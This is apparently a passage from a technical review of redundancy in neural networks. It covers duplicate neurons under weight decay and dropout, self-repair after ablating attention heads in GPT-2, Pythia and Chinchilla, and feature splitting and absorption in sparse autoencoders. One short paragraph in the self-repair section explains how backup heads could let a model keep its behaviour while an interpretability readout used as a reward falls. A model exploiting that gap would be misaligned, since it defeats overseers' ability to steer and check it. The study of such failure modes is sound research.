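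Weight decay has a clearer effect once copies exist, because spreading a weight across them reduces the penalty. Suppose that four neurons carry the same signal at full strength and a later neuron must receive that signal with a total weight of 1. A connection to one of them adds 1² = 1 to the sum of squared weights, which weight decay penalizes. Connections to all four with a weight of 1/4 each add only 4 × (1/4)² = 1/4.

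This saving doesn't contradict the first calculation, because it leaves out the four neurons' own input weights. If each has an input weight of 1, the squared weights add up to 4 + 1/4, compared with 1 + 1 = 2 for a single neuron. With four weaker copies, whose input and output weights are all 1/2, the total is again 2. So the saving on the later neuron's weights matters only when something else, such as other tasks that use the copies, already keeps them at full strength.

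If a network has four identical copies of a neuron, weight decay pushes later neurons to take input from all four. Ablating one copy then removes only a quarter of the signal.

Doimo and colleagues found clones only in networks trained with weight decay. Even if splitting a neuron doesn't increase the loss, weight decay may produce clones by shrinking any part of a weight that the task doesn't maintain, including what remains of the random starting values. This leaves each neuron with the part that is useful for the task, which many neurons have in common. Doimo and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but it fits their finding that without weight decay the chunks' errors stayed much more correlated throughout training.

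### Identical neurons receive identical gradients

Once two neurons are exactly alike, ordinary training can't separate them. Consider two ReLU neurons that both have an input weight of 1 and an output weight of 1/2. On an input of 2, each has an activation of 2, so the network outputs 1/2 × 2 + 1/2 × 2 = 2. If the correct output is 3 and the loss is half the squared error, the error is −1, and the gradients for each neuron are

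- output weight: error × activation = −1 × 2 = −2,
- input weight: error × output weight × input = −1 × 1/2 × 2 = −1.

With a learning rate of 0.1, both output weights rise to 0.7 and both input weights rise to 1.1. The neurons are still identical, so the next example gives them identical gradients again. Weight decay shrinks both neurons' weights by the same factor, so it doesn't separate them either. Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Collapse*, prove that identical neurons stay identical in any feed-forward network, for any learning rate and any choice of training examples.

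For two neurons to stay identical, their outgoing weights have to match as well as their incoming ones. If the output weights were 0.8 and 0.2, the network would still output 2, but the input weights would have gradients of −1.6 and −0.4. After one step they would be 1.16 and 1.04, and the neurons would no longer have the same activations. Ordinary training can therefore separate two neurons that have the same activations but different outgoing weights.

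Exact duplicate neurons separate only if something in training treats them differently. Dropout can separate them by turning off one neuron but not the other on a given step, so that example changes only the active neuron's weights. A penalty on a readout that includes only one of the two would also separate them.

Neurons start with different random weights, so the argument explains why duplicates persist but not how they arise. Chen and colleagues propose gradient noise as one explanation. Training estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples, so each step has a random error. This error affects two nearly identical neurons in nearly the same way, and the part that would change the difference between them shrinks as that difference shrinks.

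Noise of this kind tends to shrink the difference between the neurons. Suppose each step multiplies the difference by either 1.55 or 0.55, with equal probability. Although the average factor is 1.05, one step of each kind multiplies the difference by 1.55 × 0.55 ≈ 0.85, so over many steps it almost always shrinks towards zero.

Chen and colleagues derive an exact condition for the one-dimensional case. If θ is the distance from the point where the neurons coincide, the noise holds θ near zero when

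L″(0) + ½ D″(0) > 0,

where L is the loss and D is the strength of the noise, which increases with the learning rate and decreases with the batch size. L″(0) is negative when the loss would fall if the neurons moved apart. The condition can hold even then, as long as the noise is strong enough, so training can keep two neurons identical although the task would benefit from a difference between them.

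Duplicates of this kind waste capacity, whereas Doimo and colleagues describe useful averaging. Chen and colleagues report seeing neurons in trained deep networks collapse towards each other in this way. The same noise can also push all of a neuron's weights to zero. A pruning experiment would show that both kinds of neuron are dispensable, although only the duplicates have copies.

### Dropout makes copies useful

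Unlike weight decay, dropout directly favours copies. At a dropout rate of 0.5, each neuron has an even chance of being off on any training step, and the usual method doubles the output of the neurons that stay on so that the average signal is unchanged. If one neuron carries a signal of 1, the next layer receives either 0 or 2. The mean is 1, and the variance is

½ × (0 − 1)² + ½ × (2 − 1)² = 1.

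If four copies each carry 1/4 of the signal, each one delivers either 0 or 1/2, with a variance of 1/16. Dropout turns them off independently, so the variances add up to 4 × 1/16 = 1/4. The average signal is the same as with a single neuron, and the variance is a quarter as large. Exact copies reduce this noise as well as inexact ones would, because the noise comes from dropout and not from the neurons' own errors.

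Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Implicit regularization of dropout*, give the general form for a network with one output, a squared-error loss and dropout on its last hidden layer. The expected loss with dropout is the ordinary loss plus

(1 − p)/(2p) · Σ cⱼ²,

averaged over the training examples, where p is the probability that a neuron stays on and cⱼ is neuron j's contribution to the output, its activation times its output weight. For a signal of 1 with p = 0.5, the extra term is 1/2 with one neuron and 1/8 with four equal copies. The loss always falls when a large contribution becomes several smaller ones.

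They checked the formula by training networks with 1,000 hidden neurons on 1,000 images of handwritten digits. Networks trained with either dropout or the extra term had a test accuracy above 88%, compared with 79% for a network with neither. Dropout also made the neurons' incoming weights line up along a few directions, even from starting weights that ordinary training changes little. This alignment is more direct evidence of duplicate neurons than any increase in robustness, because ReLU neurons whose incoming weights and biases line up have activations that are exact multiples of each other.

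Nothing in the formula limits the number of copies. *An Analysis of Dropout for Matrix Factorization* (2017) found the same problem in a simpler setting, where dropout turns off terms in a sum that approximates a table of numbers. Doubling the number of terms always lowered the objective, even though dropout had seemed likely to keep the sum short. The paper's remedy is to raise the dropout rate as the number of terms grows. In the example above, the noise would stay at 1 if the rate rose from 0.5 for one neuron to 2/3 for two copies and 0.8 for four.

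However, this can't explain the duplicates in GPT-2. As Gurnee and colleagues point out, GPT-2 applies dropout to the summed output of a layer of neurons, not to the individual neurons. Dropout then erases random coordinates of the sum. Four identical neurons at quarter strength add up to the same vector as one neuron at full strength, so dropout affects both the same way and the copies don't reduce the noise.

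### Tests of dropout

Proca, Rosas and colleagues (2022), in *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks*, measured redundancy with partial information decomposition. For two neurons X₁ and X₂ and a target Y, the information I is the sum of unique parts U, a redundant part R and a synergistic part S:

- I(X₁; Y) = R + U₁
- I(X₂; Y) = R + U₂
- I(X₁, X₂; Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

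If Y is a bit that both neurons carry, all three totals equal 1, so the redundancy R is 1 and the other parts are zero. If the neurons instead carry two independent random bits and Y is 1 only when those bits differ, neither bit alone gives any information about Y, and the synergy S is 1.

Proca and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of ten neurons to either reproduce the first of two input bits (COPY) or compute whether the two bits differ (XOR). They measured redundancy as the information that both neurons in a pair carry about the state of the next layer, averaged over all pairs. Redundancy in the hidden layers increased on both tasks as the dropout rate rose from 0 to 0.5.

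They then deleted neurons from the trained networks, starting with either the most or the least synergistic. With dropout, the COPY networks kept working until more than half of their neurons were gone, but the XOR networks still failed quickly when they lost their most synergistic neurons. So how much dropout protects a network depends on what the network computes, and one that has to combine two pieces of information can stay fragile even if it stores a lot of information redundantly.

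Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, explain redundancy as a form of error correction. If a layer can carry an amount of information C and each dropout layer erases a fraction D of its neurons, a code without redundancy retains about

C(1 − D)^N

after N layers. An error-correcting code can retain about C(1 − D) however many layers there are. With D = 0.2 and ten layers, that is 11% of the original capacity without redundancy and 80% with it.

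A redundant, error-correcting code should be visible in the covariance of a layer's activations, which gives the variance along each principal direction. Four independent neurons, each with variance 1, have a variance of 1 along each of four directions, while four identical ones have a variance of 4 along one direction and zero along the other three. The variances of a redundant layer, ordered from largest to smallest, should therefore fall off quickly. In an image autoencoder trained on CIFAR10, higher dropout rates generally produced a faster fall, and the middle and late layers showed the sort of sudden drop that error correction would cause.

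This test can't distinguish duplicate neurons from other redundant codes. If three neurons carry the values A, B and A + B, a network can lose any one of them and still recover both A and B, even though no neuron duplicates another. Getting the same protection by copying each value would take four neurons. Dropout can favor either kind of code, so redundancy can increase without necessarily producing more duplicates.

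Nanda and colleagues found that dropout had almost no effect on diffused redundancy, which does not necessarily contradict these results. Their networks were already highly redundant without dropout, so there may have been little for it to add. They also measured how many neurons a new probe needs, which can stay the same while the information shared between pairs of neurons changes.

### Copies use up capacity

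If copies had no cost, dropout would leave the number of different features unchanged. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that it fell by up to half. They trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer's activations and calculated each latent's share pᵢ of the total activation. The number of effective features is then

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

F is 2 when two latents have equal shares, and about 1.4 when their shares are 90% and 10%. A single latent can represent a feature spread across several neurons, so copying a feature onto more neurons doesn't necessarily increase F.

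Bereska and colleagues trained networks with a hidden layer of 16, 32, 64 or 128 neurons on three tasks. In each task, the network had to determine whether the number of ones among four bits was odd or even. As they raised the dropout rate from 0 to 0.9, the number of effective features fell steadily, and it fell more sharply in narrow networks than in wide ones.

They propose that dropout forces each feature to occupy several neurons, which leaves room for fewer features, so the network drops the less essential ones. The effect of width fits this explanation well. If each feature had its own neurons and a task needed 12 features, a layer of 16 neurons would not have room for two copies of each, while a layer of 128 would have room for ten. Networks can pack features more tightly by letting them overlap, but extra copies still take up space that other features could use.

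The experiment is good evidence that redundancy leaves room for fewer features, but it didn't measure the number of copies directly. Accuracy fell along with the number of features, so some features may have disappeared because the noise made them too hard to learn. Dropout may also remove information that the task doesn't need. In Proca and colleagues' COPY networks, dropout reduced the information passed on from the second input, which is irrelevant to the task. Bereska and colleagues call their finding preliminary.

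A shortage of capacity could explain why Gurnee and colleagues found so few literal duplicates, since a language model has far more to represent than a classifier with ten classes. But it doesn't explain why neurons' weights were more alike in GPT-2 small than in GPT-2 medium. GPT-2 small has fewer and narrower layers, so it should have less room for copies. Both models used the same dropout rate, so dropout can't explain the difference either.

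## Does another part of the network take over when one is removed?

Removing a part may do little damage because later parts change what they do in response. To detect this self-repair, researchers compare two measures of how much a part matters.

A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. A component's direct effect is what its own output adds to a logit while every other component keeps its ordinary value. The residual stream is a sum of component outputs, so researchers can calculate the direct effect almost exactly. The total effect is the change in the logit when they ablate the component and let later components respond.

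Suppose that an attention head adds 0.5 to the logit of the right token, but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as

Δlogit − ΔDE,

the change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. Here it is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

We can't tell from the number alone where the 0.3 came from. Another head might have started doing the same job. Alternatively, a later component might normally subtract 60% of whatever the head writes, in which case removing the head also removes the subtraction, and no other part has taken over.

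### Backup heads in GPT-2

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2023) found the first well-known case of some attention heads taking over from others, in GPT-2 small. In their task, the model has to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three attention heads, called name movers, attend to "Mary" in the prompt and raise its logit. When Wang and colleagues ablated these three, other heads that had contributed little began to do the same. They named these backup name movers.

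Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how well the backups work. Ablating the three name movers reduced the margin of "Mary" over "John" only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, while the direct contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. To check whether this rise was protecting the answer, they ablated the name movers again but held the backups at their ordinary outputs. The margin fell by a further 0.57.

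### The Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout had taught GPT-2 to keep backups. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied a model trained without it, a 32-layer Chinchilla model with 7 billion parameters. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and followed the same steps for each:

1. They ran the model normally and recorded each layer's direct effect on the logit of the most likely next token.
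2. They replaced one layer's output with its output on a different prompt, which is known as resample ablation. Single replacements gave noisy results, so they used 15 alternative prompts.
3. They recorded the direct effects of the later layers again.

"The Hydra Effect" (McGrath et al., 2023) tested a language model trained without dropout. In its main example, ablating attention layer 18 substantially increased the contribution of attention layer 20, while most other attention layers hardly changed. This kind of compensation, called self-repair, therefore doesn't require dropout.

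The MLP layers, which are the layers of neurons between the attention layers, responded differently. Many of the late MLP layers normally lower the logit of the most likely token, an effect McGrath and colleagues call erasure. After the ablation, these layers lowered it less.

In the middle layers, where the compensation was strongest, both responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The repair was incomplete on average for every attention layer after layer 13. It was most predictable at layer 23, where the size of the lost direct effect explained 92% of the variance in the later layers' response. But almost all of that response came from MLP layers erasing less, rather than from another attention layer taking over.

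### Single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda ablated individual attention heads in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of its training text, and ran similar tests on other models. For each head, they looked at the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The rest of the model compensated for the removal of many heads in later layers, which is called self-repair, but this was incomplete on average and varied enormously between tokens. For the same head, the model might make up almost none of the lost effect on one token and more than all of it on another.

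Even heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B showed some self-repair, although no attention or MLP layer reads their output. The cause is normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a factor S proportional to its length before the model computes the logits. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the new factor S′ is smaller and everything that remains counts for more. If nothing else responds,

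Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE.

If the logit is 15, the lost direct effect is 0.5 and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. This drop is less than half of the lost direct effect, even though no other component has changed its output.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They treat this figure as a rough indication because self-repair was so noisy that they had to limit each token's share to between 0 and 100%.

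Part of the repair came from a few neurons that erased less when a head was missing. In Llama-7B, the most responsive neuron alone often made up for at least 10% of the ablated head's direct effect. These neurons changed from prompt to prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most responsive on more than 16% of the tokens tested.

Normalisation plays a smaller part in two later studies. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked to normalisation. This may be because they measured the margin between two answers, and rescaling adds less to a small margin than to a large logit. For example, a 2% increase adds 0.3 to a logit of 15 but only 0.08 to a margin of 4. When Gong and colleagues held the normalisation factor fixed, the GPT-2 backups kept about 80% of their increase in importance.

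### New help or less opposition?

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, separated these sources of repair on the same name task. Besides heads that retrieve the right name, models have copy-suppression heads, which lower the logit of a name that earlier heads have promoted. If the retrieval heads are missing, there is less to suppress. The loss that remains is therefore

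H = D − R − B − N,

where D is the direct effect removed, R is the released suppression, B is the change in all other heads and MLP layers, and N is the effect of normalisation. They ablated enough retrieval heads in each Pythia model to remove roughly 0.8 logits, with these results for three of the six models:

| | Pythia-410M | Pythia-1B | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct effect removed (D) | 0.797 | 0.795 | 0.851 |
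| Released suppression (R) | 0.583 | −0.045 | 0.076 |
| Other attention heads (part of B) | 0.171 | 1.106 | 0.071 |
| MLP layers (part of B) | −0.010 | −0.085 | 0.073 |
| Normalisation (N) | 0.120 | 0.045 | 0.049 |
| Remaining loss (H) | −0.067 | −0.226 | 0.581 |

A negative loss means that the margin was higher after the ablation than before it. Both small models recovered completely, but in different ways. Most of the recovery in the 410M model was released suppression, while in the 1B model it came from other attention heads, with one head accounting for at least 90% of the positive response. The 12B model recovered only about a third of the lost margin.

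The largest model, with 12B parameters, still had backups. When Gupta and colleagues held 34 responding heads at their ordinary outputs, its loss rose by another 0.30 logits. The net response from its attention heads was much smaller, at 0.07, perhaps because other heads changed in the opposite direction. These results come from one task, so they don't establish that larger models generally repair themselves less.

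Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair occurs because existing opposition within the network is released, not because a backup switches on. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the margin between the right and wrong answers. They set these core neurons to a series of doses, λ, rather than deleting them. At λ = 1, the neurons have their normal values. At λ = −1, they have the values from a matching statement with the opposite answer. At λ = 0, they are halfway between the two and carry no information about which answer is right.

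A backup that switched on would contribute nothing new until the core's signal fell below some level. Instead, the contribution of most later units followed a straight line,

E(λ) = own + γλ.

Ahmad and colleagues fitted the line to each unit's contributions at doses of 1, 0 and −1. It predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ with a median error of 9% of each unit's range. Of the 81 units they tested, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero. In 52 of those, the slope was negative, meaning that the unit contributed more as the core's signal weakened. They call these units counterweights. They also tested the ten heads they could reach in GPT-2's name circuit, and seven followed the line, all with negative slopes.

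The straight line is good evidence against a switch, but it doesn't rule out a backup. The intercept, own, is what a unit contributes when the core carries no signal. A unit with own = 0 and γ = −1.11 subtracts 1.11 in the intact model and contributes nothing without the signal, so it only opposes the core's signal. A unit with own = 1.68 and the same slope contributes 0.57 in the intact model and 1.68 without the signal. Gong and colleagues report these last two figures for GPT-2's backups. The match is only illustrative because the two studies measure contributions differently, but a head can have a negative slope and still supply the answer from another source.

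### Removing both parts

When researchers ablate two parts together, the ratio of the joint damage to the sum of the separate damages depends on how the parts work together. In the simplest cases, where removing both parts does damage of 1, it comes out as follows:

| Arrangement | Damage from removing either part | Damage from removing both | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either part is enough | 0 | 1 | no upper limit |
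| Each part adds half | ½ | 1 | 1 |
| One part works only through the other | 1 | 1 | ½ |

GPT-2's name movers and backups are closest to the first row. Gong and colleagues found that ablating both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of ablating each alone. The ratio is clearly above one, though it would be higher if the backups were perfect spares.

Ablating heads one at a time would have missed most of this backup behavior. Ranking GPT-2's heads by the damage from removing each one alone places a known backup above another head only 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Gong and colleagues instead ranked heads by how much their importance grew without the name movers, which raised that figure to 94%. It fell to 40% when they removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, so the backups respond to the loss of the name movers in particular.

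The method is less accurate elsewhere. In 11 of 12 tests covering four kinds of head, growth in importance agreed with directly measured repair, but the average rank correlation across the tests was only 0.12.

### Redundancy in Geneformer

Geneformer, the single-cell model, gave the opposite result. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* reports that removing features together had a smaller effect than the sum of removing each alone, 0.74 times that sum for pairs and 0.59 times for triples. If the features were spare copies of each other, the combined effect would be larger than the sum. This was true of only seven of the 5,000 measured effects on later features.

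Each triple took one feature from each of layers 0, 5 and 11, so an earlier feature could have been feeding a later one. If three features form a chain, removing any one of them does as much damage as removing all three, and the ratio is 1/3. A partial chain, in which the features also have some separate effects, would give a ratio between 1/3 and 1. Ablating a third feature after the other two also added very little damage in most triples, whereas if the features were spare copies, removing the last one should do the most damage.

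A companion paper, *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Kendiukhov, 2026), also gives evidence against copies. Kendiukhov ablated single features in Geneformer, and 80% of the significant effects were decreases in later features. Kendiukhov concludes that the features carry necessary rather than redundant information. If another copy could fully replace a missing feature, the later features should have stayed much the same.

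Even the overlap may come partly from the way the effects were measured. The ratios use Cohen's *d*, an average change divided by a standard deviation. In the companion paper, the calculation tracks how much each feature's change varies between cells. Suppose that two ablations cause average changes μ₁ and μ₂, that these simply add up, and that each varies independently between cells with standard deviation σ. The joint effect then has a standard deviation of √2 · σ, so the ratio is

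[(μ₁ + μ₂) / (√2 · σ)] ÷ [μ₁/σ + μ₂/σ] = 1/√2 ≈ 0.71.

For three features, the ratio is 1/√3 ≈ 0.58. The calculated ratios are very close to the reported 0.74 and 0.59, even though the calculation assumes no overlap. If the reported ratios use this standard deviation, they are weak evidence of overlap. Repeating the analysis without dividing the average changes by a standard deviation would settle the question. Either way, what the study calls redundancy is not evidence that the network stores a duplicate.

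### A second computation from the same inputs

GPT-2's backup heads are the best candidates for a real duplicate, but they duplicate a computation. Removing the name movers leaves the name "Mary" in the prompt, where the backups can still read it. Rushing and Nanda found that the backups also move names in ordinary text when nothing has been ablated. In their experiments, the backups also began moving names when given the residual stream that the name movers normally read. Both groups of heads seem to respond to the same signal, so damage to the name or to that signal could disable them both.

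Rushing and Nanda suggest that many components add whatever is still missing from the partial answer in the residual stream. If an early head fails to supply the name, a later one can do so without having been trained for ablation. This would explain why self-repair occurs in models trained without dropout. It can't be the whole explanation, because they also note that some basic heads, such as those that continue repeated sequences, don't seem to be repaired.

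The other kinds of self-repair involve even less duplication. A component can stop subtracting from an answer without holding the information that the ablated part supplied, and normalisation holds no information about the concept.

All these experiments measured the model's answer or a component's contribution to it. They didn't remove a concept such as toxicity and check whether later layers encoded it again. McGrath and colleagues left open whether the layers that compensate also rebuild the missing features.

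A backup computation could still weaken a reward based on a readout, even if the concept is stored only once. The backup heads have their own weights, so training could suppress what the name movers write while the backups keep supplying the name. A readout of the name movers' output would then fall, but the model's answer would change little.

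## Do split and absorbed features in sparse autoencoders mean that the network holds duplicates?

Ablating heads and layers shows which components an output depends on, but doesn't list the features inside them. Many researchers get such a list from a sparse autoencoder (SAE). The list often has several entries for what looks like one concept, such as one latent for words that start with a capital L and another for words that start with a lowercase l. SAE training can produce these extra entries even if the network holds the concept only once.

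### How a sparse autoencoder works

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on the activations of a layer of 512 neurons in a small language model. Given an activation vector **x**, the encoder calculates how active each latent is:

f_i = ReLU(**e**_i · (**x** − **b**) + c_i).

The decoder then rebuilds the vector from the active latents:

**x̂** = **b** + Σ f_i **d**_i.

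The encoder weights **e**_i and the bias c_i determine when latent *i* is active, and the decoder direction **d**_i is what it adds to the reconstruction. The vector **b** is the same for every input. Training minimises

‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ Σ f_i.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, called the L1 penalty, keeps most latents at zero on any one input. Each **d**_i has a fixed length of 1. Otherwise, training could halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction by doubling every **d**_i and halving every f_i. Newer TopK SAEs have no penalty and keep only the *k* largest activations for each input.

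This loss does not depend on how the network computed **x** or on what later layers do with it. The latents are a compact description of the activations. Bricken and colleagues take no position on whether networks are really composed of features or features are just a convenient way to describe them.

### Splitting

Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 latents. Their best-known example of feature splitting involves base64, a way of writing data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. As Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) summarise it in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, a smaller SAE had one latent for base64 text, and a larger one had three, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text.

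A small calculation shows how this can happen without any duplication in the network. Suppose that every base64 token has an activation of **b64** + **s**_j, where **b64** means "this is base64" and **s**₁, **s**₂ and **s**₃ stand for the three equally common kinds. All four vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. Three possible dictionaries give these results for each token:

| Latents | Squared error | Total activation |
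|---|---|---|
| One, along **b64** plus the average of the three **s**_j | 0.67 | 1.15 |
| Three, each along **b64** + **s**_j | 0 | 1.41 |
| Four, along **b64**, **s**₁, **s**₂ and **s**₃ | 0 | 2 |

A small SAE with only one latent for base64 leaves some reconstruction error, which an SAE with more latents can remove completely. The four-latent dictionary matches the network's own directions, but the three-latent dictionary reconstructs the activations equally well with a lower sparsity penalty, so training favours it. Each of its three latents contains **b64**, although the network in this example writes that vector only once.

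The same saving applies to unrelated features. Leask and colleagues describe a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents would be enough, with two active for a blue square. With nine latents, one for each combination, only one needs to be active at a time, but "blue" appears in three of them.

### Absorption

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) identified a less obvious form of splitting, in which a general latent remains but fails to activate on some inputs that fit it. Let **w**₁ and **w**₂ be perpendicular unit vectors, where **w**₁ is the direction for "starts with S" and **w**₂ is the direction for the word "short". The activation on "short" is **w**₁ + **w**₂, because the word also starts with S.

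With one latent for each direction, both latents have an activation of 1 on "short", and the L1 penalty is 2 (times λ). Now point the second latent along **w**₁ + **w**₂. Its decoder direction must have length 1, so it is (**w**₁ + **w**₂)/√2, and an activation of √2 ≈ 1.41 reconstructs the input exactly. The general latent can stay at zero, which it does if its encoder weights are **w**₁ − **w**₂:

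- on "short", (**w**₁ − **w**₂) · (**w**₁ + **w**₂) = 1 − 1 = 0,
- on an S word with no latent of its own, (**w**₁ − **w**₂) · **w**₁ = 1.

The penalty on "short" falls from 2 to 1.41, and nothing else gets worse. Training can also get there gradually. If the second latent takes over a fraction δ of **w**₁, the penalty is

(1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²),

which falls all the way from δ = 0 to δ = 1. Chanin and colleagues prove a similar result for decoder directions of any length, where the penalty falls from 2 to 1. So an SAE has a reason to absorb a general feature into specific ones even if the network represents that feature perfectly cleanly, with one direction that is always present when it should be.

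They confirmed this on artificial data with four known features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When a specific feature occurred only together with a more general one, the SAE absorbed the general feature into the specific one. Absorption weakened but did not disappear when the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time. It also occurred in a variant of the TopK SAE, which has no L1 penalty, because representing two features with one latent leaves room for another latent to activate.

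To look for absorption in a real model, they gave Gemma-2-2B prompts such as "tartan has the first letter: T" and trained a linear probe for each letter on the residual stream. They compared the probes with the latents of existing SAEs with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents. No SAE's first-letter latents classified words as well as the probes did.

In one SAE for layer 3, latent 6510 identified words starting with S fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.81. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect classifier scores 1. But latent 6510 did not activate on "short", which the probe classified correctly. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", activated instead. Its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But it activated about five times as strongly as latent 6510 does when active, so it contributed a similar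 amount of the S direction.

Ablating latent 1085 lowered the logit of S relative to the other letters by more than 6, while no other latent had an effect as large as 0.5. After the part of its decoder direction along the S probe was removed, ablating the latent no longer had a significant effect. This is good evidence against a second encoding of "starts with S". The model was using the same direction for "short" as for other S words, and the SAE had assigned that direction to a different latent.

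Chanin and colleagues also measured how often this happens:

absorption rate = absorbed tokens / tokens the probe classifies correctly.

A token counts as absorbed if the probe identifies its letter correctly, all the main latents for that letter are inactive, and one other latent clearly has the largest effect on the answer and points at least slightly in the probe's direction. Absorption appeared in every language-model SAE tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones. The rate was higher in SAEs with more latents and in those with fewer latents active at once, but showed no obvious trend across layers. These rates are probably too low because they leave out cases where several latents share the absorbed feature or where the main latent is only weakly active. The measurements stop at layer 17 because by about layer 18 attention has moved the letter information to a later position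 in the prompt.

Absorption can make the removal test give the wrong answer. Ablating latent 6510 leaves the original direction in place on the word "short", so the model can still identify that the word starts with S. A researcher might wrongly conclude that a second copy has taken over. Removing the probe direction from the activations themselves would avoid this mistake.

### One network, many dictionaries

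If latents were the network's own units, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They paired the latents of two SAEs to maximize average cosine similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7. Two SAEs with 131,000 latents each, trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30%. Two SAEs with about 32,000 latents each, trained on the much smaller Pythia-160M, shared 42%.

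Low overlap doesn't prove that the latents are artefacts. If a layer had a million features and each SAE learned a random 131,000 of them, two SAEs would share only about 13% of their latents, even though every latent was real. Some of the latents that Paulo and Belrose found in only one SAE had clear interpretations. Overlap was higher for smaller dictionaries and for SAEs trained with an L1 penalty.

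*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) offers a different explanation. The team trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. About 52% of latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. The unstable latents occupied fewer dimensions than the stable ones, and the dimensions that best described them in one SAE also described the unstable latents in the others well. The SAEs seem to divide the same region of activation space differently, just as one can describe a plane with any pair of perpendicular axes.

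Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern with 100 artificial features in a space of 32 dimensions, 20 of them confined to a single plane. Features outside the plane reappeared in almost every SAE, but those in it reappeared only about 25% of the time. GPT-2's unstable latents are a less clear case, since they spread over roughly 60% of the available dimensions, and Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that the explanation covers all of them.

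*Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) reports that latents with many close neighbours were the most stable in TopK SAEs trained on Pythia-70M. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that SAEs choose axes arbitrarily within a shared region, because such latents should then be the least stable. A stable latent and its best match in another SAE were also active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match. So when latents match between SAEs, they usually match in behaviour as well as direction. The arbitrary choice of axes may still explain the unstable latents.

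Even a perfectly stable latent could be an artefact, because training rewards every SAE for splitting and absorbing features. Of the SAEs that Gerasimov and colleagues tested, those with an L1 penalty were the most stable, with under 1% of latents unstable, but that penalty is what rewards absorption in the calculation above.

Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of different sizes by moving latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one, which they call stitching. If the reconstruction improves, the new latent carries information that the smaller SAE missed. If it gets worse, the smaller SAE already covered that information, and the combined dictionary adds it twice. In a comparison of GPT-2 dictionaries with 768 and 1,536 latents, 657 latents in the larger dictionary had no close counterpart in the smaller one, and the other 879 seemed largely to cover information that the smaller one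 already covered.

They then trained a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 latents. It described each latent with about four units from a dictionary of 2,304. The latent for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into units for scientists, famous people, German things and words starting with E, among others. The units explained only 55% of the variation in the decoder directions, so the latents are not just combinations of these units. But if "German" forms part of the latents for many German people, counting those latents would greatly overstate how many times the network stores "German".

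### Many latents on one curve

Some features may need more than one dimension. A network might represent the days of the week as points on a circle, so that Sunday is next to Monday. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on points from a circle and found that adding latents kept lowering the loss slightly. The latents tiled the circle, each covering a short arc.

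If the decoder directions of 24 latents are evenly spaced around a circle, neighbours are 15 degrees apart and have a cosine similarity of 0.97. Even with eight latents, the similarity between neighbours is 0.71, just above the usual threshold of 0.7. A search for near-duplicates would therefore find many, even though the data contain only one circle.

Tiling curved features could take up most of a large dictionary. Suppose the error on a curved feature falls as n^(−β) when *n* latents represent it, and the *i*-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to i^(−(1+α)). If β is smaller than α, adding latents to common curved features eventually lowers the loss more than finding rarer features does. In one simulation with a small β, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

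Michaud and colleagues don't know whether SAEs trained on real networks behave this way. When they let the points vary in distance from the centre as well as in angle, the SAEs stopped tiling and extra latents soon stopped helping. If real features vary similarly in strength, tiling may explain few of the similar latents that researchers find.

### Near-copies in the same dictionary

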